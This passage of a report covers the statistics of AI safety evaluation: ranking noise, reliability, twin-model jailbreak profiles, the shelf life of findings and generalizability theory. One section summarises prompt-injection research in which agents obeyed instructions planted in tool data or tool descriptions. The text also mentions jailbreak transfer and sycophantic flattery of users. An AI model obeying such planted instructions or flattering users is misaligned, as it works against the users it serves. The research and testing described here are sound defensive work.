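If the true rates are the same on a second task, the two tests have a 36% chance of ranking the models in opposite orders. With five such tasks, there is an 81% chance that at least one shows the wrong order. Reducing the risk of a wrong order on a single task to 5% would take about 1,300 prompts per model. The documentation for the statistics package *evalci* (2026) warns that a gap of 2 points is often within the noise even with a few thousand questions, and that the margin of error can more than triple when the analysis accounts for repeated answers to the same question. Giving both models the same prompts usually helps, because they tend to fail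 on the same ones.

Many published reversals look like what chance would produce. *Multicultural Spyfall* (2026) rates models on a game of bluffing and deduction. A Qwen model and Gemma 3 12B, rated 1,016 and 1,003 overall, swapped places in four of ten scenarios. Each rating within a scenario has a margin of error of about 35 points, so even if Qwen's true lead were 13 points in every scenario, chance would reverse the pair in about three of the ten. In every scenario, the top two models rated clearly above the rest and the bottom model clearly below.

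*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) compares pairs of models on how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy, before and after adjusting for differences in accuracy. The adjustment reversed the order of the two models in 265 of 720 comparisons. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions at random, only 122 of those reversals appeared in at least 95% of the samples.

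Correlations across only a few models can also arise by chance. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between safety on AgentHarm and the ability to recognize harmless records of an agent's work on another benchmark, R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The near-zero result is also uncertain, since leaving out one developer's models could move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

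### How noise weakens the correlation between tasks

Noise also makes the correlation between two tests' scores weaker than the correlation between the models' true failure rates. Each measured score is a true score plus noise. If the noise in the two tests is independent, it doesn't change the covariance (how much the scores vary together) on average. But it increases the spread of both sets of scores, which weakens the correlation because correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two spreads.

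The size of the effect depends on each test's reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between models. Suppose the true failure rates of a group of models have a standard deviation of 3 points around a mean of 10%. With 100 prompts per model, sampling noise also has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the reliability is 9/(9 + 9) = 0.50. With 400 prompts, it is 9/(9 + 2.25) = 0.80. Even if each model had the same true failure rate on two tasks, scores from tests of 100 prompts each would correlate at only about 0.50.

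The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction in 1904:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Correcting an observed correlation of 0.60 for reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.80 gives 0.60/√(0.75 × 0.80), or about 0.77. Researchers can estimate a reliability by splitting the prompts in half, correlating the models' scores on the two halves, and using 2h/(1 + h) to convert that correlation h to the reliability of the full set. A correlation of 0.60 between halves gives a reliability of 0.75.

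The correction is least reliable when the noise is greatest. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, simulated psychological tests with realistic amounts of noise and a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and 10% of them were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The same problem occurs in research on language models, where one corrected correlation in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) exceeded 1 in 42% of resamples. Rouder and colleagues note that adding participants doesn't remove the bias, because it only makes researchers more confident in a correlation that is too low. In AI tests, where models take the place of participants, this means adding prompts before adding models.

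Spearman's formula also assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated. If one grader misjudges the same model in the same direction on both tasks, the correlated errors can raise the observed correlation, as *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* explains. The correction would then raise it further. Even a sound correction estimates the correlation between tests of unlimited length, so a buyer with two short tests still has to choose using their noisy rankings.

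Noise is unlikely to explain all the disagreement between safety benchmarks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found an average correlation of 0.29 between privacy rankings from different benchmarks. With reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.80, correcting for noise would raise that only to 0.37. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems. Among the rest, benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content, often had correlations near or below zero with each other. Benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning agreed consistently for the same models, so the problem isn't simply that all benchmarks are too noisy. Desai and colleagues suggest that a concept like bias may cover several different things.

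### Checking a reported reversal

Readers can check most reported reversals with a few calculations:

1. Make sure that the order of the models or the tasks really changes. If only the size of the gap changes, compare the odds as well, and look for rates close to 0% or 100%.
2. Work out a margin of error for each gap. For failure rates p and q with n separate prompts per model, it is about 1.96 × √((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))/n). Both gaps should exceed their margins, in opposite directions. The opposite effects of map-reduce on Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 pass easily, at about three times their margins or more.
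3. Don't accept a significant gap on one task and a non-significant gap on another as evidence of a difference between the tasks. With 200 prompts per model, 20% against 30% is significant and 20% against 26% is not. But the two gaps differ by 4 points, with a margin of about 12.
4. Ask how many comparisons the researchers could have chosen from. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, show two models that differ by seven correct answers out of 5,761 but change order between a test of adjective order and a logic puzzle. They present it as a selected example, and their 1,348 models form about 908,000 pairs, so chance alone would produce some striking cases.
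5. Look for differences between the tasks that have nothing to do with their subject. Luo and colleagues also found two models with nearly equal scores on a set of humour questions, one about 30 points better when the correct option was A and the other about 35 points better when it was C. Two tasks with different shares of A and C answers could reverse such a pair. Familiarity can matter too. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), models' rankings on two sets of maths problems became much more alike after each model had practised on the task.

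## What stays constant for a given model

Some of a model's results stay the same across tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o almost never invented facts under pressure, whatever the subject. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found the same models at the top and bottom of their safety rankings whichever grader they used. How far this constancy extends depends on whether "the model" means a product name, a training recipe, a checkpoint (one saved set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts), or a checkpoint together with the software that runs it.

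### Names, recipes and weights

A company can put different checkpoints behind one name. Liu and colleagues' *Robustness Over Time* compared three dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Version 1106 did better on jailbreak tests but did worst of the three on misclassification and hallucination. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because users complained that it praised even their harmful ideas (Gubailovsky, 2026, *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more*, a Russian news article). A sycophancy test of "GPT-4o" during those days would have measured a different model from the one users had before and after. Because of the hacking filter in Anthropic's September tests, Opus 4.8 wrote many of the answers recorded under Opus 5's name.

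The model behind a name can also stay stable over time. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (2026), the independent developer NinjaHawk asked Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 questions every day through a fixed version of Anthropic's coding software. NinjaHawk chose questions that the model got right only some of the time, because it was always right or always wrong on about 97% of the 2,336 candidates, and those would hardly have shown a small change. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. The last change, −1.5 points with a standard error of 1.8, is consistent with anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 2. The project measured accuracy rather than resistance to pressure, so it doesn't rule out a change in robustness.

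A training recipe is the data and procedure that produce a model. Kumar credited Constitutional AI with Claude's resistance to pressure. This is a claim about a recipe, and it implies that another model trained the same way would also resist.

The same weights can run on different software. Dutta and colleagues reran 167 conversations with two small models after changing both the software and the precision of the stored numbers, from 4 bits to 16. They measured how much more often a model gave a false answer when earlier messages asserted it than when those messages quoted it as unverified. For Llama 3.2 3B, the difference was 58.1 points before the change and 59.1 after. For Qwen 3.5 4B, it rose from 4.1 to 8.1 points. The Llama result suggests that a large effect can persist when the software changes, though the 95% interval for the shift in that effect runs from −8.6 to +10.8 points.

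### Twins from one pretraining run

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether a model's weak points come from its recipe or from the particular training run. They started from 25 data recipes, each a large collection of text with its own sources and filtering. Each recipe already had three models with 1 billion parameters, from separate runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The three runs used the same data but different seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in training, in this case the starting weights and the order of the data.

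Chang and colleagues then gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and had an AI classifier mark the refusals. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals, and its profile is the set of its failure rates on all the prompts. To compare two models, they correlated the two profiles and applied Spearman's correction for noise.

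| What the two models have in common | Average correlation between profiles |
| --- | --- |
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Chang and colleagues call the first kind of pair identical twins, and these fail on almost exactly the same prompts. Two models from different runs on the same data resemble each other only slightly more than two models trained on different data. The averages for the three kinds of pair followed this order in all 25 recipes.

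These correlations can be turned into a breakdown like the one for failure rates by model and task. Suppose that a model's failure rate on a prompt is a sum of independent parts: one common to all 150 models, one from the data recipe, one from the pretraining run and one from the order of the safety training. If all the profiles have the same spread, the correlation between two models equals the share of the variance that comes from the parts they have in common. That gives

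- common to all models: 0.779
- data recipe: 0.811 − 0.779 = 0.032
- pretraining run: 0.984 − 0.811 = 0.173
- order of the safety training: 1 − 0.984 = 0.016

More than three-quarters of the variation in a profile therefore does not depend on the particular model. Some prompts get past nearly all of the models and others past hardly any, which is unsurprising for models with the same architecture and safety data. The remaining 22% varies between models, mostly because of the pretraining run.

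### Which prompts and how often

Correlation doesn't reflect the overall failure rate. If one model fails 10 percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their profiles still correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues therefore analysed the models' average failure rates separately, and the recipe mattered much more for these than for the profiles. The table's first column divides up the 22% calculated above, and the second gives their results for the average rate.

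| Source of the difference between models | Which prompts a model fails on | How often it fails overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data recipe | 14% | 49% |
| Pretraining run | 78% | 32% |
| Order of the safety training | 7% | 19% |

The 49% is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. Still, a claim that some training data make models safer on average could hold for a training recipe, whereas the list of prompts that break one model mostly reflects that model's particular pretraining run.

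Even for the average rate, one model represents its recipe poorly. When Chang and colleagues compared pairs of recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons ranked the two recipes in the opposite order from their six-model averages. A single model's rate estimated its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 points, almost as large as the standard deviation of 3.5 points between recipes. Averaging three pretraining runs per recipe would cut the standard error to 3.44/√3, or 1.99 points.

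Their results also cover rankings of attacks. A subset of the prompts combined 300 harmful requests with 91 ready-made attack templates. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on its twin in 67% of pairs. After a new pretraining run on the same data, it stayed the best in only 27%. The 67% isn't directly comparable to the correlation of 0.984, which has sampling noise removed. Each template's success rate rests on just 5 to 24 prompts, so two good templates can easily swap ranks by chance.

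Larger leads were less likely to reverse. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed on that model's twin 2.2% of the time and on a model from another run of the same recipe 25.3% of the time. For leads above 20 points, the rates were 0.05% and 8.9%.

A jailbreak found on one model can still work on the others. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on each model and tried them on a model from another training run of the same recipe. The second model failed 93% as often as the first. This suggests that most attacks carry over, and that models differ mainly in which attacks work best.

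A profile is distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. Using one model from each run as a reference, Chang and colleagues matched each of the other 75 models to the reference from its own run without error. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they were still right 98% of the time. They identified the data recipe less reliably, succeeding for 24 of 50 models even with all but one of the prompts. Guessing would have been right for about 1 in 25, so the recipe leaves some trace. In their experiment with nonsense words, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that effects on individual questions were repeatable for one model and unrelated between models.

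### Repeating a run from the same seed

If the seed determined the profile, a developer could make it reproducible by publishing the data, the code and the seed. Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining one of the models twice more with its original seed. Models from any two of these three runs correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.985 for twins and 0.814 for different seeds under the same recipe. Sharing a seed therefore closed only about a sixth of the gap between different seeds and twins.

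Training runs that start with identical weights, data and settings can still diverge, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and different orders produce slightly different rounding errors. In one test of three such runs, the weights of two runs differed by about 0.00025% of their overall size after one training step. After 100 steps the difference was about 2%, and a full run has more than 69,000 steps. Chang and colleagues also trained models that shared only the starting weights or only the data order with another run, and neither made the models detectably more similar.

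A checkpoint thus has a highly stable profile over prompts, but its training recipe doesn't determine that profile, even if the recipe includes the seed. Two models need to descend from the same trained weights to have the same weak points, so someone who repeats the pretraining has to look for the weak points again.

All of this evidence comes from one family of small models, the largest of which had 1 billion parameters. The gap between twins and other models of the same recipe was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion, so there is no steady trend that we could extrapolate to models hundreds of times larger. Testing this would take a lot of computing time, since earlier researchers needed about 15,000 processor-hours for each of ten runs at 7 billion parameters.

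The 0.984 also describes an unusually mild change, because the twins saw the same safety examples in a different order. A company updating a product may change the examples too. For one recipe, Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other safety data and found almost the same gap (0.178 compared with 0.175). But they were comparing models that all had the new data, so the result doesn't show how much of a profile stays the same when the safety data changes.

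The classifier was also a weakness because it missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 52.8%, which an audit reduced to 27.8%. If it made the same mistakes on twins' similar answers, it would have inflated their correlation. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. Before correction for noise, the correlation between twins' profiles was 0.156 higher than that between other pairs' using the human labels, and 0.203 higher using the classifier's. The human figure has a wide interval (0.036 to 0.294), but it supports the main result.

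### Instructions hidden in data or in tool descriptions

A model can have a stable profile on cases other than prompts, such as the different places where an AI agent can encounter an attacker's instruction. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) compared two of these places by planting the same text in each: the data that a tool returns, such as a search result, and the description that tells the agent what the tool does. They tested 13 models in AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and office settings.

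Attack success depended heavily on where the instructions were planted, and the effect ran in opposite directions for different models. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through data and 74.6% through descriptions, while the rates for GPT-4.1 were 54.9% and 6.8%. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 switched order in vulnerability when the planted text moved. In 403 attempts, GPT-5.4 never obeyed an instruction planted in data, but it obeyed 18% to 41% of those in descriptions, depending on the setting. GPT-4o, which had resisted pressure to invent drugs and court cases, obeyed 92% of the instructions hidden in Slack data.

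Sakib and colleagues asked whether a model's weaker place stays the same when the task changes. For each model, they found the weaker place in three of the settings and predicted that it would also be weaker in the fourth. This prediction was correct in 40 of 52 cases (76.9%, 95% interval 59.6% to 92.3%).

This average combines two different groups. Seven of the models were weaker in the same place in all four settings, so all 28 predictions for them were correct. For the other six models, 12 of 24 predictions were correct, no better than tossing a coin. Always guessing "data" would have been right in 34 of the 52 cases, only six fewer than the predictions based on each model's record.

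The practical benefit is uncertain for the same reason. A tester who attacked each model in its predicted weaker place would have succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for one who always used data. The interval for this 6.6-point gain runs from −1.5 to 18.2, which includes zero. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 account for all of the gain. Together they add 7.3 points to the average over the 13 models, so the predictions slightly lowered the success rate for the other 11 on average.

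Sakib and colleagues also tried four of the models in a much smaller test outside AgentDojo, with four scenarios of their own.

| Attack success rate | AgentDojo, data | AgentDojo, descriptions | Small test, data | Small test, descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% | 65% | 65% |
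| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 4.8% | 25% | 75% |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 were each more vulnerable to instructions in the same place in the new test as in AgentDojo. Llama 3.3 70B had been more vulnerable to instructions in data in all four AgentDojo settings, but in the new test it was more vulnerable to those in descriptions. The new test had only four scenarios, each repeated five times, so its rates are imprecise. The reversal still suggests that a trait can hold across four kinds of work within one benchmark and fail outside it. All the AgentDojo comparisons also used one basic wording of the planted text, so nobody knows whether the more vulnerable place would stay the same with different wording.

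Other models in the same family were a poor guide to where a model was more vulnerable. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both come from OpenAI, but GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable to instructions in data and GPT-5.4 to those in descriptions. When Sakib and colleagues chose where to attack based on results from the rest of a model's family, 41.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 44.0% when they used only the model's own results from the other three settings. Trying just five pairs of attacks on the model in the new setting worked about as well, with a success rate of 44.1%.

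### How quickly findings expire

Many claims about robustness concern a family of models, or language models in general, and the members of these groups keep changing. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured how long such claims last. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by model release date and compared the line's value at the end of September 2026 with the size in the original paper.

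| Verdict | Share of the 50 findings |
| --- | --- |
| Expired (a fifth of the original effect or less remains) | 44% |
| Weakened | 34% |
| Persists | 16% |
| Strengthened | 6% |

One of the findings, from 2023, was that 55% of the references ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake. Under Queen and Zou's rule, this finding would expire once the trend line fell to 11%. Recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent references. According to Gubailovsky, expired findings lasted about 16 months on average. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within six weeks of the paper that reported it, but they kept describing Black women in a stereotyped way for more than three years.

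Newer models no longer tend to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They are less susceptible to jailbreaks and prompt injection, though still vulnerable, and more likely to praise whatever the user prefers. People call both giving in to objections and praising the user's preferences sycophancy, so a statement that newer models are "less sycophantic" would be right about the first and wrong about the second.

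"Expired" describes a trend across developers, not any particular model. Queen and Zou note that a finding can expire even if the effect is still strong in some models, so a company can't assume that the agent it uses has lost the fault. The sample may also make findings look more short-lived than they are, because developers have good reason to fix a famous failure. Most of the expired findings were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, while those that persist mostly concern preferences and judgement.

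Publication is slow compared with these changes. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compare language models and found that the median model was already 474 days (15.6 months) old when the results appeared. Turner (2026), in a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives the example of an April 2026 paper that reports doctoral students outperforming "generative AI" on written questions. All of its AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The result may be correct for GPT-4o, whose weights don't change, and is out of date only as a claim about generative AI.

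*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that applying a fixed discount for age would not solve this, because a new release may barely change one result and overturn another. It lists accuracy levels, rankings, thresholds and refusal behaviour among the conclusions often most sensitive to a new release, and most claims about robustness are of these kinds.

### Traits of a model family

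A model family could still have a lasting character if its developer kept using similar data and methods, but the evidence for this is thin. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) compared older and newer members of model families on a measure of honesty about the limits of their knowledge. The newer model scored higher in all four usable pairs, with the largest gain between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini. But four pairs could not give a p-value below 0.125, because with even odds for each pair, all four would go in the same direction 2 times in 16. The researchers had planned on eight pairs but lost four, one because DeepSeek V3's provider no longer offered it. Liu and colleagues found that upgrades in the Llama and Qwen families often didn't improve robustness, and in Parikh's scenes Claude Opus 5.5 gave way where its recent predecessors had not.

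The twin study suggests that some traits of a model family may last longer than others. If its results hold for large models, a successor from a new pretraining run will have new weak points even if the developer changes nothing else, but its overall failure rate may stay close to its predecessor's because the data are similar. A new version built on the same pretrained weights should keep more of the old weak points. Outsiders often can't tell which kind of update they have received, so it is sensible to start testing the new version with prompts that broke the previous one. If the new version handles those prompts safely, that is only weak evidence that it is safer overall.

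## Test designs that separate the model from the task

Generalizability theory is a general method for estimating how much of a student's mark reflects the student and how much reflects the particular questions and the person marking them. Lee Cronbach and colleagues published it in 1972, and Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is a common reference. Researchers now apply it to AI tests, with models in place of students. They treat each score as the sum of a model effect, a task effect, an interaction and noise, estimate how large each part typically is, and use those sizes to predict how well a planned test would tell models apart.

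The method needs a crossed design, in which every model does every task. If testers give model A only email and model B only web research, a 10-point gap between them could come from the models, the tasks or the pairings of model and task, and testers can't tell which. A crossed design lets them estimate each contribution separately. The typical size of a contribution, expressed as a variance, is called its variance component.

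### Why more prompts can't replace more tasks

For ranking models, the result is a generalizability coefficient between 0 and 1:

G = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / tasks + residual variance / (tasks × prompts per task))

The model variance is the real spread between models, averaged over all tasks of the given kind. The other two terms are sources of error in the ranking. The task effect does not appear because a hard task that raises every model's failure rate equally does not change their ranking.

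Suppose the model variance is 4, the interaction variance is 12 and the residual variance is 80, and each task has 20 prompts.

| Tasks | Error from interaction | Error from residual | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

Adding prompts to a single task shrinks only the residual term. Even with unlimited prompts, G on one task can't exceed 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25. A team that can run 320 prompts gets a G of 0.25 by using them all on one task and 0.80 by spreading them over 16 tasks.

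A test can look reliable and still have a low G. If testers split the 20 prompts of one task in half and use the agreement between the halves to estimate the reliability of the whole, they should get about (4 + 12)/(4 + 12 + 4), or 0.80. Both halves contain the same interaction between model and task, so the estimate counts it as a real difference between the models. Yet scores from two tests on different tasks would correlate at only about 0.20.

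Whether the interaction counts as error depends on the claim. Statisticians call a factor random if the tested cases stand for a wider set, and fixed if the conclusion covers only the tested cases. A company that will use an agent only for the four tested tasks can treat task as a fixed factor. The interaction is then part of what the company wants to measure, so the coefficient for the four-task test rises from 0.50 to (4 + 3)/(4 + 3 + 1), or 0.88.

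The task effect also matters for claims about a level, such as "fails less than 5% of the time", so testers use a stricter figure called the dependability coefficient. It adds the task variance, divided by the number of tasks, to the denominator. If the task variance is 48, the 16-task test has a dependability of 4/(4 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 3) = 0.50. A test that is long enough to rank models can therefore be too short to estimate how often they fail.

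Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in their February guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

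The guidance recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. These mixed models usually work in log-odds, so a gap between tested models that varies in percentage points but not in log-odds doesn't count as an interaction. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, illustrates another use with tests of 22 models, which averaged about 83% on both a set of simple table questions and a set of logic problems. On the table questions, a model's repeated answers to the same question were more consistent, but its performance varied more from question to question. A tester with money for more answers would therefore gain relatively more from adding new questions to the table set and from repeating existing questions in the logic set.

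### What five models and four benchmarks can settle

Gringras's study of scaffolds includes a generalizability analysis of 80 safety rates, covering five models on four benchmarks under direct use and three scaffolds. To test whether a model would keep its position relative to the others if the scaffolds and benchmarks changed, Gringras treated both as random factors. The generalizability coefficient (G) was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

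The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of the random variance. The published figures imply that a model's own effect was typically about 2.6 percentage points and its interaction with a benchmark about 9. In a separate breakdown of individual responses, the interaction explains 1.9% of the variance and the model's main effect 1.5%. The interaction can still matter for benchmark scores because 77.6% of the variance in that breakdown is residual, mostly differences between single safe and unsafe answers, which largely average out over hundreds of questions.

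The interval is so wide mainly because there are only five models. In the example above with four tasks, the models' average scores should have a variance of 8, of which 4 is real and 4 is error. An analyst estimates the real part by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the observed averages. With five models, the observed variance can easily be below 4 by chance, which makes the estimate negative. Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) did in a study of automated essay marking, following Brennan and Cronbach.

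If the effects follow a normal distribution, the analyst knows the size of the error exactly, and the true value of G is 0.50, a study of five models would still estimate G as 0 about 26% of the time. The middle 95% of estimates would run from 0 to 0.82, much like Gringras's interval. With 50 models, they would run from about 0.22 to 0.65.

Four benchmarks are also too few to represent safety tests in general. Without the sycophancy benchmark, G rises to 0.58. It is 0.37 with a method that can include the sixth model, which lacks sycophancy results, and 0 on the data before exclusions. Gringras calculated the main interval by resampling only the models, so it doesn't reflect how much G might change with other benchmarks. A projection to 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds gives 0.51, but it relies on the same uncertain variance components. Given these data, the safety ranking could hold up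 well on new benchmarks or not at all.

Testing more models helps only if the models are reasonably independent. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and warn that many are modified copies of a few base models. Counting each copy as an independent model makes an estimate look more precise than it is.

### How many prompts, graders and runs

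Graders, prompt wordings and repeated runs can each be added to the formula as another factor. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulates three AI models marking 120 pieces of student writing. Each grader marks every piece five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions. Here the pieces of writing take the place of the models under test, and G measures how well the marks rank them.

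| Wordings × graders × runs | Calls per piece of writing | G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Repeated runs with one grader and one wording agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, which many researchers would report as excellent. But the runs share that grader's tendencies, so their agreement doesn't show what scores another grader would give. Using two graders with two wordings each is more informative than using one grader with four wordings, though both take four calls. Kishore had also built a flaw into the data by giving longer answers extra marks. Neither the agreement between runs nor G revealed it, because both measure whether scores are repeatable rather than whether they are right.

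*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real data. Three AI judges graded 141 answers to prompts from an MLCommons safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety rate, and disagreements between judges about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judge's prompt accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, but its interaction with the judge added 12.4%. Compared with a baseline of one judge and one wording, using three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight runs would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the baseline cost.

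Collecting more answers without varying the judge can make the reported uncertainty less accurate. When Messing used one judge and one wording to decide which of two chatbots had won each of 2,000 matches, the usual 95% intervals contained the target value only 78% of the time. The intervals had narrowed around that judge's verdict, which differed from the average over all the judges and wordings.

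The best way to spend an evaluation budget depends on the test. On MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, an answer key replaces the judge, and differences between questions within a subject made up 72.2% of the variance, while prompt wording made up 2.7%. Messing left out a fifth wording that did not ask for a letter, so the software cut off many answers before the model gave one. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording to 70%. This kind of analysis should include only wordings that leave the task unchanged.

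Scaffolds can also affect the gap between models. Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranks agents on 89 command-line tasks. Its published margins of error reflect only variation between reruns of those tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. Messing used results from six scaffolds to estimate how much the gap between models depends on the scaffold, and found an interaction of about 3.5 points. When the margins also accounted for this interaction and the choice of tasks, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

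Messing's analysis of the safety answers concerns the average safety rate, and it leaves out any tendency of a judge to favour particular models. That tendency is what matters most for a ranking. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured it in 350,000 judgments of chatbot answers. With a single judge, adding questions can raise G only as far as

model variance / (model variance + model-by-judge variance)

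This is the same kind of ceiling as the 0.25 for a single task. With judges drawn from six current models, the ceiling was 0.92 for the Arena-Hard questions and 0.80 for the MT-Bench questions. To reach a G of 0.8 with 30 questions, Arena-Hard needed one judge and MT-Bench needed five.

The marking method also matters. MT-Bench needed three judges with its own instructions, scale and reference answers, but 18 with a general 0-to-5 scale and a wider panel that included weaker judges. In a smaller test, judges who only chose the better of two answers hardly differed in which models they favoured, and the ceiling rose to 0.99. But an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first, so testers who use this method need to run every comparison in both orders.

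Anand also found that 99.8% of the repeated calls had at first returned a cached copy of the earlier response, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Testers should check for caching before they conclude that results don't vary between runs.

The right number of prompts, graders and runs varies from test to test. Messing recommends a small crossed pilot with a few settings of each factor, then a larger test with resources concentrated on whichever factor contributed most to the variation in results.

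### Designs for narrower questions

A fully crossed test of models, tasks, scaffolds, wordings and graders is often too expensive. Cheaper designs can answer one part of the question.

| Design | What it isolates | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross prompt sets with graders | The grader's effect on the same answers | More grading, but no new answers from the models |
| Change one factor at a time | That factor's effect from one starting point | Few runs, but no information about interactions |
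| Fit a threshold curve for each task | How far a model's threshold moves between tasks | Every level of pressure on every task |
| Sort questions by prior certainty | Differences between tasks that certainty doesn't explain | Dozens of preliminary answers per question |
| Predict a held-out kind of task | Whether a model's pattern carries over | Several different kinds of task |
| Item response theory with a check for unusual prompts | Prompts that are harder for some models than their overall scores predict | Many models and prompts |
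| Equivalence test | Whether an effect is too small to matter | Often thousands of answers |
| Preregistration | Results that don't depend on choices made after seeing the data | Planning time and less flexibility |

**Prompt sets and graders.** A crossed design like Khan and Hadfield-Menell's shows only how much graders disagree. To find out which grader is right, testers need people to label a sample of answers, preferably including many on which the graders differ.

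With four factors and three settings each, changing one factor at a time takes nine combinations, and crossing them all takes 81. The smaller design suits questions about causes, such as the one Gringras tested by giving the answer options back to the workers in map-reduce. It can mislead when factors interact. In Gringras's main data, the interaction between scaffold and benchmark explained about three times as much variance as the scaffold alone, so comparing the scaffolds on a single benchmark would have revealed little about how they performed on the other benchmarks.

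**Threshold curves.** To test a claimed vulnerability threshold, researchers can give each model its own threshold on each task:

k*(model, task) = overall average + model effect + task effect + interaction

A hierarchical model estimates all these thresholds together, along with how much they vary. It also pulls imprecise estimates towards what the rest of the data predict. Suppose a model's threshold averages 2 steps of pressure but is estimated at 3 on one task with few questions. If the sampling variance of that estimate equals the usual variance between tasks, the combined estimate is 2.5. If the interaction between model and task is small, the models' thresholds stay roughly the same distance apart on every task, even if they all move. The pressure has to be strong enough to carry most of the curves past 50%, or the thresholds will again be extrapolations. Testing ten models on six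 tasks, with 40 questions per task and six levels of pressure, already requires 14,400 answers.

**Prior certainty.** Guo and colleagues questioned the model repeatedly before applying pressure, so they could compare subjects using only answers it had been certain of. The answers used to sort questions by certainty shouldn't also serve as the baseline for measuring change. If a model gets a question right in five of five preliminary runs partly by luck, it will probably do worse in the next five even without pressure.

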